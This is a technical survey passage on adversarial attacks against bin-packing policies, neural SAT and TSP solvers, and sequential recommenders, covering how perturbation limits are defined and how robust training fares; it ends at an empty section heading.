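The attacker is a second neural network, also trained by reinforcement learning. It has a window of N boxes and acts before every placement:

1. It observes the boxes in the container and the next N boxes on the conveyor.
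2. It moves one of those N boxes to the front.
3. The packer places that box.
4. Another box enters the window from behind, and the attacker chooses again.

The attacker's reward is the negative of the packer's, so it gains from any space left empty at the end. Choosing one box to move to the front is much simpler than reordering the whole window, since with N = 20 there are 20 choices instead of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. This restriction weakens the attacker little, because the packer can only place the front box and the attacker can revise the order of the rest at the next step.

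Factories have devices that work in the same way. *A Constant Factor Approximation Algorithm for Reordering Buffer Management* (Avigdor-Elgrabli and Rabani, 2012) studies a buffer with room for k items. Whenever the buffer is full, the operator chooses one item to release, and the next one enters. A car plant can use such a buffer in front of its paint shop to group cars by colour, and floor space limits how many cars can wait there. Unlike an ε on pixel values, N therefore has a physical meaning, which is the number of boxes that can wait beside the line.

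A packer also benefits when it can choose the order of the items. In *SHORE*, Shi and Majewicz Fey (2026) train a robot to choose which waiting box to pack next, where to put it and which way up.

Pan and colleagues motivate the attacker by observing that a trained packer will sometimes fail on a random order. The attacker finds such orders quickly. It seems unlikely to be used in a real warehouse, because it would need to see into the container, control the buffer and have trained against that particular packer.

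### How much space the packers lose

In the main experiment, the container measures 10 × 10 × 10. Each side of a box is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, which gives 125 types of box. The test set has 3,000 sequences of 150 boxes each. Pan and colleagues trained a separate attacker for every packing method and window size, and let the packers see only the front box.

Two of the eight methods are learned. *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (2025) describes PCT (packing configuration tree), in which the tree's inner nodes represent the boxes already packed, its leaves represent the possible placements of the current box, and a network picks a leaf. CDRL, an earlier learned method, works only on a grid. The other six follow fixed rules, several of which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *RoboBPP*, a set of tests for packing robots.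 DBL puts each box in the lowest, leftmost place where it fits, LSAH keeps the surface area of the packed boxes small, HMM adds as little as possible to the occupied volume, and MACS tries to preserve usable space.

| Method | No attack | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 15 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT (learned) | 76.6% | 63.6% | 58.7% | 50.9% | 40.5% |
| CDRL (learned) | 74.1% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 54.6% | 51.0% |
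| OnlineBPH | 64.1% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| DBL | 63.6% | 40.4% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 21.3% |
| BMF | 62.0% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 33.7% |
| LSAH | 60.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% | 38.6% | 35.6% |
| HMM | 56.1% | 49.1% | 46.5% | 43.4% | 40.4% |
| MACS | 53.0% | 43.0% | 40.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% |

PCT packs best without an attack, but at N = 20 it loses 36 points and falls level with HMM, a fixed rule that started 20 points behind. CDRL loses less and finishes about ten points ahead of both. The ranking of the fixed rules nearly reverses at N = 20, with the two that fill the most space in the ordinary order dropping to the bottom and the two weakest rising to the top.

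This reversal does not occur with boxes whose length and width can take any value between a tenth and half of the container's side. With these boxes, BMF is the weakest of the four fixed rules tested, both without an attack (42.1%) and at N = 20 (14.1%), while LSAH does best under attack. PCT drops from 65.6% to 30.4%. Results under attack on one mix of boxes are therefore a poor guide to which fixed rule is safest on another.

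Each figure also reflects only the best attack that one trained network found, not the true worst case, and a better attacker could only lower the figure. A method may look robust partly because its attacker was poorly trained.

### Training on both orders

Packers can train against the attacker. The obvious way, an existing method called RARL, is to train only on sequences that the attacker has reordered, but this makes a packer overcautious on ordinary ones. Pan and colleagues instead maximise a weighted sum:

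η(π, Pᵒ) + α · η(π, Pʷ)

π is the packing policy, and η is the average share of the container it fills. Pᵒ stands for boxes in their original order, Pʷ stands for boxes in the attacker's order, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the attacked sequences.

Their main algorithm repeats three steps instead of optimising this sum directly. It first trains the attacker against the current packer. It then trains a third network, which also moves boxes to the front but receives the same reward as the packer. This network is penalised for departing from the original order and, with weight α, for departing from the attacker's choices, so its sequences fall somewhere between the two. Finally, the algorithm trains the packer on those sequences.

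A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound that relates the intermediate sequences to the weighted sum. The bound subtracts an error term with (1 − γ)² in the denominator, where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. For packing, Pan and colleagues set γ to 1, which makes the denominator zero. The bound then guarantees nothing, so only the experiments support the method.

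In these experiments the packer sees as many boxes as the attacker. The table gives the share of the container filled in the original order and then with every sequence reordered, for α = 1.

| Window | PCT | RARL | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5 | 76.2% → 64.9% | 74.6% → 66.7% | 77.4% → 66.5% |
| N = 10 | 76.4% → 55.7% | 74.3% → 63.3% | 76.0% → 63.8% |
| N = 15 | 76.8% → 48.6% | 73.2% → 58.7% | 76.6% → 58.5% |
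| N = 20 | 77.0% → 41.9% | 72.0% → 58.7% | 76.1% → 58.5% |

At N = 20, the weighted sum scores almost 17 points higher than PCT under attack and one point lower in the original order. RARL does equally well under attack but scores five points lower than PCT in the original order. α matters less than one might expect. At N = 20, reducing it to 0.3 lowers the score by about six points under attack and raises it by only 0.6 in the original order. A version without the third network needs less computation and also resists the attack (57.6% with α = 1), but it fills only 73.4% in the original order.

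Under attack, PCT gains little from seeing the whole window, because the attacker decides which box comes next. At N = 20, it fills 41.9% of the bin, compared with 40.5% when it sees only the front box.

The gains are smaller for boxes of continuous size. At N = 10 the weighted sum raises the attacked score from 41.4% to 45.3%, compared with 55.7% to 63.8% for whole-number sizes. The continuous results for N = 20 need caution because the published attack scores for PCT and RARL are within 0.1 points of those for N = 15 in every column, although a larger window should do more harm. One set of runs may have been entered twice.

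Pan and colleagues also tested their packers, without retraining, on 10,000 boxes of 4,668 kinds from a generator that imitates real orders. The packer trained with N = 20 filled 52.9% of a pallet-sized space, compared with 48.7% for PCT. This is some evidence that training on difficult orders also helps with unfamiliar boxes, though the packer trained with N = 15 beat PCT by only about two percentage points.

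### Reordering also selects boxes

The attacker leaves each box unchanged but can affect which boxes get packed by changing their order. A container holds about 30 of the 150 boxes in a sequence. Without an attack, these are the first 30 or so to arrive. The attacker sees N boxes at the first step and one more after each placement, so n packed boxes come from the first n + N − 1 arrivals, and the other N − 1 are still waiting.

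With N = 5, PCT packs about 27 of the 31 boxes that have arrived, so the attacker leaves out only four. With N = 20, it packs about 22 of 41, so the attacker chooses nearly half of the boxes to leave out.

The published averages show that PCT and MACS pack smaller boxes under attack. Boxes in the test set have an average volume of 27 units. Dividing the filled volume by the number of packed boxes gives an average of about 25.5 units for PCT without an attack and 18.6 at N = 20. MACS packs more boxes at N = 20 than without an attack, 27.0 instead of 21.5, but fills less of the container. DBL is an exception, since it packs only 8.5 boxes at N = 20 before a run ends, and their average volume is about the same as without an attack.

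Pan and colleagues limited N because they worried that an attacker free to permute the whole sequence might "trickily select certain types of items" instead of learning to find difficult orders. The limit reduces this selection but does not remove it. Their charts show that the packed boxes become smaller as N grows, and at N = 20 the sequence that reaches the packer has a clearly different mix of sizes.

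An attacker can't skew the mix of sizes for long, because every box it holds back takes up a place in the window. If it keeps postponing large boxes, they fill the window and leave it little to choose from. Over a very long run, the boxes that leave the window must match those that enter, apart from the N − 1 still inside. This may partly explain why, in runs with N of 15 and 20, the attacker favoured small boxes at first and later chose sizes almost evenly. Selection matters here because a run lasts only 20 or 30 boxes. The same window would distort the mix much less if the container held 500.

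To separate the two effects, one could draw new sequences with the same mix of sizes as the attacked ones, put them in random order, and measure how much the packer fills. Any remaining loss would come from the mix. The five-item example avoids this problem because both rules keep opening bins until they have packed every item.

### When a bad result is the packer's fault

Pan and colleagues explain that small boxes make packing harder because, at the bottom, they often fail to form a flat surface for the larger ones that follow. The attacker looks for boxes that leave no good support, so sorting by size may not work as an attack. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 × 2 × 2 container and four boxes that fill it exactly: one of 1 × 2 × 2, one of 1 × 1 × 2 and two unit cubes. Their packer can still fit the boxes from smallest to largest, but it cannot place the third box in the order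 cube, 1 × 1 × 2, 1 × 2 × 2, cube.

That order is difficult but possible to pack. If the last figure is the height, a packer could stand the 1 × 1 × 2 box beside the first cube, put the largest box in the other half and set the last cube on top of the first. A packer that fails here has put one of the first two boxes in the wrong place, although the information it had at the time could not have shown this.

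In three dimensions, other orders can make it impossible to pack every item, which lowers the best possible score. Take a crate 3 units long, 1 wide and 2 high, with three unit cubes and a plank of 3 × 1 × 1. They fill the crate if the plank comes first or last. If it comes second, a cube is already on the floor, so the plank has to go on top, and the other two cubes can't get underneath. This cannot happen in one-dimensional packing, because a packer that knew the whole list could still put any item in any bin, whatever the order.

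A fall in the share of the container filled from 77% to 42% may combine bad decisions by the packer with sequences on which no packer could have reached 77%. The share alone does not separate these two causes. Separating them would require finding the best possible packing for each altered order, with all boxes known in advance. This is easy for five items but a hard optimisation problem for 30 boxes in three dimensions.

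Whether a reordering is plausible depends on where the boxes come from. In the simulation, each box is drawn independently, so every order of the same 150 boxes is equally likely and none would look suspicious. Real lines are less random. One of the three industrial datasets Wang and colleagues collected, from a maker of household goods, has 16,767 records in time order, with long runs of identical boxes. An attacker that broke up those runs would produce valid sequences that the factory would never produce. Wang and colleagues single out PCT and the adjustable method as effective for logistics, where sizes vary widely, and recommend PCT and another learned method for repetitive production lines.

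### Other ways to limit a change of order

Under the window limit, the attacker can move a box forward by at most N − 1 places, because the attacker has to see it first, but can delay it until the run is over. This suits a buffer with no deadlines, but is poorly suited to a line where every box has to leave within a few minutes.

Maximum displacement is the largest number of places that any item moves, in either direction. Swapping the first two items of the five-item list gives a displacement of 1, and sorting the list from small to large gives 3. The measure suits cases where items arrive slightly early or late, such as when several conveyors merge. It also limits the attacker's choice of which boxes reach the packer, because if no box may move more than d places, the first n − d arrivals must be among the first n boxes delivered. With d = 4 and n = 27, the attacker has to include the first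 23 arrivals, whereas a window of five lets it hold back any four boxes, including the very first.

Another measure counts inverted pairs, meaning pairs of items whose relative order has changed. The swap inverts one pair and the sorting inverts seven of the ten. This number equals the fewest swaps of neighbouring items that would produce the new order, so it works as a budget when moving one item past another takes effort each time. However, a single item can move far while the count stays relatively small. In a sequence of 150 boxes, bringing the last box to the front inverts only 149 of the 11,175 pairs.

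Precedence rules require certain pairs of items to keep their order. For example, heavy boxes may have to come before fragile ones, or everything for the last delivery stop before anything for the first. If an attacker breaks one of these rules, the sequence is invalid because the warehouse would never send it. These rules can apply alongside any of the numerical limits.

None of the numerical limits keeps the result the same. Swapping two neighbouring items is the smallest possible change by either displacement or inverted pairs, and one such swap reduced the number of bins first-fit used from three to two.

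### Sequences with no original

Some recent work drops the original sequence. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes two kinds of short program for one-dimensional online packing. Packing rules score the bins that have enough room for the current item, and generators produce lists of items that are hard to pack. Each round tests every rule against every generator and computes the strongest mixture of each. The language model then writes a new rule to beat the mixture of generators and a new generator to beat the mixture of rules. A generator scores well if the rules use many more bins than a reference value to pack its lists.

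The instructions for a generator fix the bin capacity, the number of items and the permitted sizes, which are whole numbers from 1 to one less than the capacity. The difficulty is supposed to come from the arrival order and from how successive items relate to one another. One generator produced sequences that seem easy to pack at first but leave the free space scattered over many bins in pieces too small to use. Another combined groups that fill a bin exactly with groups that narrowly miss doing so, and added pairs that make a tempting but poor fit. It then sorted all the items and shuffled the list in short blocks.

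Tests on Hard28, a published set of difficult lists, measure the effect of order more cleanly than the container experiments because the packer must pack every item. Best-fit used 8.45% more bins than the reference when the items came in random order, and 40.02% more when the same items were sorted from small to large. A rule that the same kind of program search had developed on a fixed distribution also used 40.02% more on the sorted lists. The rule developed against the generators used 12.45% more on the sorted lists and 8.06% more in random order.

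This freedom is useful for finding weaknesses. The reference value is the minimum number of bins when a solver can prove it and a lower bound otherwise, so some of the measured waste may be unavoidable. However, the score does not account for whether a generated list resembles what a warehouse would receive. During training, at least 30% of the lists come from an ordinary random distribution, which stabilizes the search but does not make the generated lists more realistic. Ke and colleagues leave the trade-off between difficulty and realism to future work.

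## Logic and routing problems: changes whose correct answer can be proved

Hart and colleagues could find the right answer for any altered packing list by applying two quick rules. For many other problems, solving one altered instance may take so long that an attacker cannot do it thousands of times. The attacker can instead make only changes whose effect on the right answer follows from a short proof. Boolean satisfiability and the travelling salesperson problem allow such changes.

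Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as (v1 or not v3), that must all be true. Each clause is made up of literals, which are variables or their negations, and is true if at least one of its literals is true. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true and unsatisfiable otherwise.

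The travelling salesperson problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip that visits each city in a set once, given the distance between every pair. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly, although specialised programs solve many large ones.

### An attack that updates the answer

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked neural networks that predict answers to these problems. They suspected that the usual tests overstated how well the networks perform. Training a network requires many instances with known answers, and the datasets that researchers can produce tend to cover an easier part of the problem and contain accidental patterns that reveal the answer.

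Their attack changes the standard formula in two places:

max L(θ, x̃, Ỹ), over all x̃ in G(x, Y), where Ỹ = h(x̃, x, Y)

Here x is the original instance and Y is its known solution. G(x, Y) is the set of altered instances the attacker may use, which replaces the norm limit. The function h computes the new solution Ỹ from Y. The loss compares the network's answer with Ỹ instead of Y.

Geisler and colleagues call such a set of changes, or perturbation model, sound if the answer Ỹ is certain to be correct, and efficient if finding Ỹ does not require solving the altered instance from scratch. A sound perturbation model can change the answer. Their changes to logic formulas keep the answer the same, so they are semantics-preserving. Their changes to routing problems add a city, which makes the old tour incomplete, but they can prove what the new tour is.

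### Three rules for logic formulas

An attacker who knows one satisfying assignment for a formula may add or remove any literals, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that is true under that assignment. The assignment still satisfies every clause, so the new formula is satisfiable too.

The formula (v1 or v2 or not v3) and (v1 or v3) has the known solution v1 true, v2 false, v3 true. The literals that agree with this solution are v1, v3 and not v2. The formula may become (v1) and (v3 or not v1), because the first clause still contains v1 and the second still contains v3. Removing v3 from the second clause as well would leave (v1) and (not v1), which cannot both be true. The rule forbids that step because it would leave the second clause with no literal that agrees with the solution.

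Unsatisfiable formulas have two rules of their own:

- The attacker may delete literals, as long as each clause keeps at least one. A shorter clause is harder to satisfy, so an assignment that satisfied the new formula would also have satisfied the old one, and no such assignment exists.
- The attacker may add, change or remove whole clauses, as long as some group of clauses that is unsatisfiable by itself stays in the formula. Researchers call such a group an unsatisfiable core. Nothing elsewhere in the formula can repair a contradiction inside the core.

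For example, the clauses (v1 or v2), (not v1) and (not v2) cannot all be true. Deleting v2 from the first clause leaves (v1), which still conflicts with (not v1). Adding the clause (v3 or v4) also leaves the formula unsatisfiable, because the original three clauses still cannot all be true.

### Adding a city to a tour

Suppose an attacker adds a city Z to a routing problem whose shortest tour has length L\*. Inserting Z between cities A and B replaces the direct trip with two trips, which costs a detour of

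Δ(A, B) = d(A, Z) + d(Z, B) − d(A, B)

where d is the distance between two cities. Geisler and colleagues allow the new city if the pair with the smallest detour, out of all pairs of cities, consists of neighbours P and Q on the old shortest tour. The new shortest tour is then the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

The proof starts from an arbitrary tour of the enlarged problem:

1. Let A and B be the cities on either side of Z in this tour.
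2. Remove Z and travel directly from A to B. This reduces the length by exactly Δ(A, B).
3. The result is a tour of the old cities, so its length is at least L\*.
4. The tour with Z was therefore at least L\* + Δ(A, B) long, and Δ(A, B) is at least Δ(P, Q).

No tour can be shorter than L\* + Δ(P, Q), and inserting Z between P and Q gives a tour of exactly that length. The argument holds for any distances, including ones that do not come from a map.

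Consider four cities at the corners (0,0), (4,0), (4,4) and (0,4) of a square. The shortest tour follows the sides and has length 16. If the attacker adds a city at (2,−1), just below the bottom side, the detours are:

| Pair of cities | Detour |
|---|---|
| Bottom side | 0.47 |
| Either diagonal | 1.96 |
| Left or right side | 3.62 |
| Top side | 6.77 |

Inserting the new city between the two ends of the bottom side adds the least length, and that side belongs to the old tour, so the new optimum is 16 + 2√5 − 4, or about 16.47. To add several cities, the attacker can repeat the check for each one, updating the tour and the list of cities after each insertion.

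### What the attacks did to neural solvers

The main target was NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. It represents the formula as a graph with a node for each literal and each clause, and a link between each clause and its literals. The network passes information along these links several times, computes a score for each literal and combines the scores into one prediction.

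Geisler and colleagues let the attack change 5% of the literals, or add 25% more clauses under the rule that preserves a core. The attack uses the network's gradients to choose the most damaging changes. A single gradient step reduced accuracy from 79% to 26%. Recall, the share of satisfiable formulas that the network recognises as satisfiable, fell below 50% when only 0.2% of the literals were changed, or two in a formula of 1,000.

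They also continued training the network on adversarial examples. This raised accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 54.0% but lowered accuracy on SATLIB, a public collection of test formulas. The four-point gain is a weak result because, if half the formulas are satisfiable, as in NeuroSAT's own training data, a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would score 50% under any label-preserving attack.

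The team attacked two routing networks by adding five cities. ConvTSP predicts which connections belong to the shortest tour, and DTSP predicts whether a tour below a given length exists. Neither performed well after these additions. For DTSP, the answer has to be updated because adding a city can change it. In the square example, a tour of at most 16.2 exists before the attacker adds the fifth city but not afterwards, so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no".

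Geisler and colleagues ran classical solvers on the altered unsatisfiable formulas and found that the solvers finished faster than on the originals, so the network was failing on formulas that were easier for conventional programs. The speedup makes sense for deletions, since a clause with a single literal settles one variable immediately.

The practical stakes are modest. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) reports that networks of this kind still cannot compete with the best conventional solvers on formulas from real applications, where those solvers handle millions of variables. Its stated reason for studying them is to understand how neural networks reason in a simple setting, and a test with provably correct answers suits that purpose well.

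### What the size of a change measures here

For images, the perturbation limit ε has to be small because a larger change might alter the correct label. The SAT rules need no such limit, because they keep the formula valid and its label correct even if an attacker rewrites nearly all of it.

Geisler and colleagues still use a budget because it limits distribution shift, which is how far the altered formulas drift from those the network trained on. If half of a formula's literals are replaced, an error might only show that the network wasn't trained on anything similar. That explanation is less plausible after two replacements.

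The number of edits is still a rough measure of that drift. *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (2025) trained NeuroSAT on random formulas with three literals per clause and 4.7 clauses per variable. Accuracy was 95.5% on new formulas with the same ratio, 97.6% at a ratio of 3.5, and 99.4% at a ratio of 6. The task became easier in both directions, probably because random formulas are hardest near the training ratio. Adding 25% more clauses to such a formula would raise its ratio from 4.7 to about 5.9. If the network then fails, the change in ratio alone is unlikely to be the cause, and the attacker's choice of clauses matters more.

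### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Researchers have often found that making an image model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. One possible cause is a norm limit wide enough to include inputs with a different true label, as with the handwritten digits.

NeuroSAT's training data would produce this conflict in an extreme form. *Augment with Care* (Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2022) points out that flipping one literal in one clause turns each satisfiable formula in that data into an unsatisfiable one. Suppose an evaluation allowed any single flip and kept the old labels. A model would count as robust on the satisfiable formula only if it answered "satisfiable" for both formulas in the pair, and as robust on the unsatisfiable one only if it answered "unsatisfiable" for both. No model can do both, so even a perfect solver could not exceed 50% robust accuracy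 on such pairs.

This cannot happen under a sound perturbation model, because every altered instance comes with its own correct answer, so a solver that is right on every instance is also right on every permitted alteration. Geisler and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently expressive network does not have to trade off accuracy against robustness.

That claim is only about what a network could represent. It doesn't show that training will find such a network, or that the network would be small and fast enough to use. For an NP-hard problem, there is a large gap between what a network could represent and what is practical, and the drop on SATLIB after adversarial training shows that a trade-off can appear in practice.

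### Nearby instances that the rules miss

The SAT rule for satisfiable formulas depends on one recorded solution. In the earlier example, (v2) and (v1 or v3) is satisfiable, since v1 and v2 can both be true. The rule still excludes this formula because v2 is false in the recorded solution, so no literal in the first clause would agree with that solution. An attacker who knew a second solution could reach this formula.

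The routing condition also excludes some cases where the answer is obvious. If the new city lies at the centre of the square, inserting it on a diagonal adds no length, because the centre lies on that line. The diagonals are not part of the old tour, so the condition fails. The best new tour still follows the old one, with the centre inserted on any side, and has length 17.66. The proof gives a lower bound of only 16, so it cannot show that this tour is the shortest.

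How much the attacker must know in advance differs between the rules. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a formula by reading through the clauses. To delete literals from an unsatisfiable formula or add clauses to it, the attacker only needs to know that it is unsatisfiable, but to remove or change clauses, the attacker must know a core. To insert a city, the attacker needs the old shortest tour, which may take a lot of computation to find. If the starting tour is longer than the shortest one, the new tour is not certain to be optimal, but its excess length is no greater than before, provided it uses the shortest detour.

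Duan and colleagues use changes that need neither a solution nor a core. One is resolution, which takes a clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, and adds a clause that follows from them. From (v1 or v2 or not v3) and (v1 or v3) it produces (v1 or v2), because v1 or v2 must hold whether v3 is true or false. Another deletes any clause that contains all the literals of a shorter one. Adding (v1 or v2) makes (v1 or v2 or not v3) redundant, so the attacker can delete it. The result is (v1 or v2) and (v1 or v3), which has the same solutions as the original.

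These changes were developed for training, not for attacks. Before it sees any labels, the network learns to represent two altered versions of a formula similarly. A simple classifier then learns from 100 labelled formulas. On data like NeuroSAT's, the classifier reached 86.4% accuracy when the altered versions contained clauses added by resolution, but only 55.6% when they contained the same number of random clauses. This suggests that preserving the label matters a good deal for learning.

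These rules don't ensure that an altered instance is typical. In a formula that describes a circuit, the clauses represent particular components, so deleting literals at random may leave a formula that describes no sensible circuit. Similarly, a new city that satisfies the routing condition may be located in the sea. These are still valid SAT and TSP instances whose answers are certain, so they can expose a solver's mistakes, but they don't show how often it will make those mistakes in normal use.

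### When only the direction of the change is certain

For many optimisation problems, finding the optimum is impractical even before anything is changed. *ROCO* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires only that the attacker's changes cannot make the best possible answer worse. The attack succeeds if the solver's own answer gets worse.

Suppose a solver finds a tour of length 102 for the original problem and 106 for the altered one. Nobody knows the shortest tour in either case, but the change cannot have made it longer, so the gap between the solver's tour and the shortest one must have grown by at least 4.

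Lu and colleagues obtain this guarantee in two ways. They can loosen a restriction, for instance by deleting the requirement that one computing job finish before another starts. Every old schedule is then still allowed. They can also lower a cost, for instance by halving the distance from one city to another, which cannot lengthen any tour. They used the second method on a version of TSP in which the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. With 20 cities and up to 20 changes, the average tours had these lengths, in millions:

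| Solver | Original | Random halvings | Trained attack | Increase under trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.935 | 1.914 | 2.186 | 12.9% |
| Furthest insertion | 1.609 | 1.585 | 1.747 | 8.6% |
| MatNet (neural) | 1.462 | 1.424 | 1.471 | 0.6% |
| LKH3 | 1.460 | 1.420 | 1.461 | 0.1% |

Nearest neighbour always travels to the closest city not yet visited, so one shortened connection can lead it into a bad route. LKH3 repeatedly improves a complete tour and is hardly affected. Halving randomly chosen distances shortened the tours of all four solvers, as expected. The trained attack avoided connections that the solver was already using.

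Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, had its largest loss on a different task, choosing sets that cover as much valuable material as possible while touching a limited number of unwanted items. The attacker added valuable items to some sets, which can only raise the best achievable total. With a one-second limit, however, Gurobi's average total fell by 24%, from 18.89 to 14.27. On larger instances with a five-second limit, it fell by 12%. Gurobi can prove an optimum given enough time, so the attack mainly slowed it down. Lu and colleagues also found that, without a time limit, Gurobi took much longer on the altered instances.

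This weaker guarantee misses some failures. If the optimum falls from 100 to 80 while the solver's answer improves from 102 to 98, the gap grows from 2 to 18. The attack does not count as successful because the solver's answer got better, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a solver is robust.

The change can also move the problem out of its original class. The original distances obey the triangle inequality, under which a direct trip is never longer than a trip through a third city, but halving one distance can break that rule. For example, if B to C is 3, A to C is 12, and A to B is halved from 10 to 5, the trip from A to C through B falls to 8, which is shorter than the direct trip. The altered problem is still valid for a general solver, but it may not be a fair test of a method designed for distances that obey the inequality.

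### Harder instances and less certain answers

Recent searches for hard instances differ in how they establish the right answer. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack networks that balance several goals at once, such as two different costs for the same tour. The attack moves the cities' coordinates along the network's gradient and rescales them to the permitted range after each step. Without a proof of the right answer, they run a conventional solver on the altered instance and compare its solutions with the network's by hypervolume, a single number that is higher when solutions are both good and varied.

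The attack widened one network's gap to the conventional solver to 7.09% on a two-goal packing problem with 100 items. But the conventional solver is only approximate, and after adversarial training one network beat it by 2.23% on a delivery problem with 100 stops. A small gap can therefore mean that both methods did badly. The comparison is still useful for ranking networks. Adversarial training seems to have worked better here than it did for NeuroSAT, reducing one network's gap from 1.40% to 0.06% on two-cost tours of 100 cities from an unfamiliar distribution.

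Fravel and colleagues use exact solvers, which prove their answers, so they search for instances that take a long time to solve. For SAT, the search generates formulas with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, runs three solvers on each and keeps those on which even the fastest solver is slow. The hardest formula took 12.0 seconds, compared with 0.47 seconds for the hardest one that random search found with the same number of trials.

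A fourth solver, march, needed only 0.63 seconds for that formula. Some of the difficulty also depended on chance, because the routing solver Concorde makes random choices. One 20-city problem took it 9.97 seconds during the search but 1.31 seconds with new random choices. Another still took 7.99 seconds, longer than any of the 58 standard problems of up to 300 cities that the team measured. Fravel and colleagues present such results as a lower bound on how badly a particular solver can perform, and do not claim that the instances are hard for every method. Their searches on four problems used about 184,000 hours of processor time.

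A search can also build instances whose best answer is obvious from their construction. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short programs that output difficult instances, then simplified the best programs by hand. One target was best-fit bin packing with items arriving in random order. Their simplified list has six items that each fill a sixth of a bin and seven that each fill a seventh.

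Two bins are enough if the sixths go into one and the sevenths into the other. The items add up to exactly two full bins, so any packing into two bins must fill both, and no mixture of sixths and sevenths fills a bin exactly. In a random order, best-fit almost always mixes the two sizes in the first bin and then needs a third. With larger numbers in place of six and seven, the expected ratio approaches 1.5, whereas the best previous example had reached 1.3. The language model's instance had already reached 1.497. It consisted mainly of five items of one size and seven of another, and the researchers easily generalised that pattern to obtain the limit of 1.5.

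## Purchase and payment histories: replacing or adding items

Nobody can prove which film a person would have watched next if her viewing history had been different, whereas an attacker who adds a city to a routing problem can prove what the new shortest tour is. Researchers who alter such histories either assume that the old answer is still right or measure something other than correctness.

A sequential recommender reads the items a person has bought, watched or played, in order, and predicts the next one. It looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each item, combines the vectors in order and gives every item in the catalogue a probability. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) uses the item the person actually chose next as the true label.

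Banks apply similar models to payments. Each entry in a bank history has an amount, a time and a merchant category, such as drugstore or cash machine. A classifier uses the whole sequence to predict something about the client, such as whether she will fail to repay a loan.

### Item numbers have no distance

An L2 or L∞ limit on item numbers is meaningless because the numbers are only names. Suppose a shop sells a kettle as item 501, a novel as item 502 and a teapot as item 9. Replacing the kettle with the novel changes the number by 1, while replacing it with the teapot changes it by 492, although the teapot is much more like a kettle. Renumbering the catalogue would change both distances without changing the purchases. L0 still works because it only counts how many entries differ. For two sequences of the same length, researchers usually call this count the Hamming distance.

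Counting changed items treats every change as equally large, whether the new item is a novel or a teapot. Attacks on text can choose replacements from lists of synonyms, but Yue and colleagues point out that no such lists exist for items. They compare the items' learned vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They require a similarity of at least 0.5, so a replacement's vector can be up to 60 degrees from the original's.

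These vectors come from the recommender under attack, so the similarity limit is not an independent check. If the model has given an item the wrong vector, a bad replacement can pass the limit. The vectors also reflect how people use items, not whether one item can replace another. A tent and a sleeping bag may have similar vectors because campers buy both, but someone who has just bought a tent is more likely to need a sleeping bag than a second tent.

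### Four sets of limits

Other researchers restrict where changes occur or favour items that occur together in real histories. Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, replace items at chosen positions. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, add items to the histories a recommender learns from. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, try to make the added items resemble real behaviour.

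| Study | Permitted change | Number of items | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Replace items anywhere | 2 on MovieLens-1M, 1 on other datasets | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original |
| Tan and colleagues | Replace the first, middle or last item, or several at the end | 1 to 5 | Replacement chosen near the original's vector |
| Du and colleagues | Add items at the end, before training | 2 on MovieLens-1M, 1 on Steam and Beauty | No limit |
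| Zhang and colleagues | Add items at the end | 10 on MovieLens-1M, 2 on Steam and Beauty | Preference for items that occur with the promoted item |

MovieLens-1M contains film ratings, Steam contains video games, and Beauty contains products from Amazon. Replacing or adding the same number of items can alter a history much more in one dataset than in another. Histories average 165 films in MovieLens-1M but nine products in Beauty, so adding two products lengthens an average Beauty history by more than a fifth.

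Yue and colleagues tested four recommenders on five datasets. They report Recall@10, the share of people whose real next item is among the model's top ten, and NDCG@10, which also increases as that item ranks higher. If the real item has rank r in the top ten, NDCG@10 is 1/log₂(r + 1), so it is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. It is 0 for any rank below tenth.

On MovieLens-1M, the recurrent network NARM had an average NDCG@10 of 0.624. Replacing at most two films in histories of up to 200 reduced it to 0.154, and Recall@10 fell from 81.5% to 32.6%. One replacement had a smaller effect on the other datasets, reducing NARM's NDCG@10 from 0.334 to 0.209 on Beauty and from 0.770 to 0.630 on a larger MovieLens collection.

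A simpler attack, which also swaps in neighbouring items, left NARM at 0.622 on MovieLens-1M. Swapping in similar items can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on which ones the attacker picks. The loss was by far the largest on MovieLens-1M, the second densest of the five datasets. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' suggestion that recommenders are more robust on dense datasets, where each person has used a larger share of the catalogue. But MovieLens-1M was also the only dataset on which the attack could replace two items, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of density from that of the size of the change.

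They imposed both limits to keep the altered histories from standing out, but they didn't test this with human judges or a detector.

### Why the last item matters most

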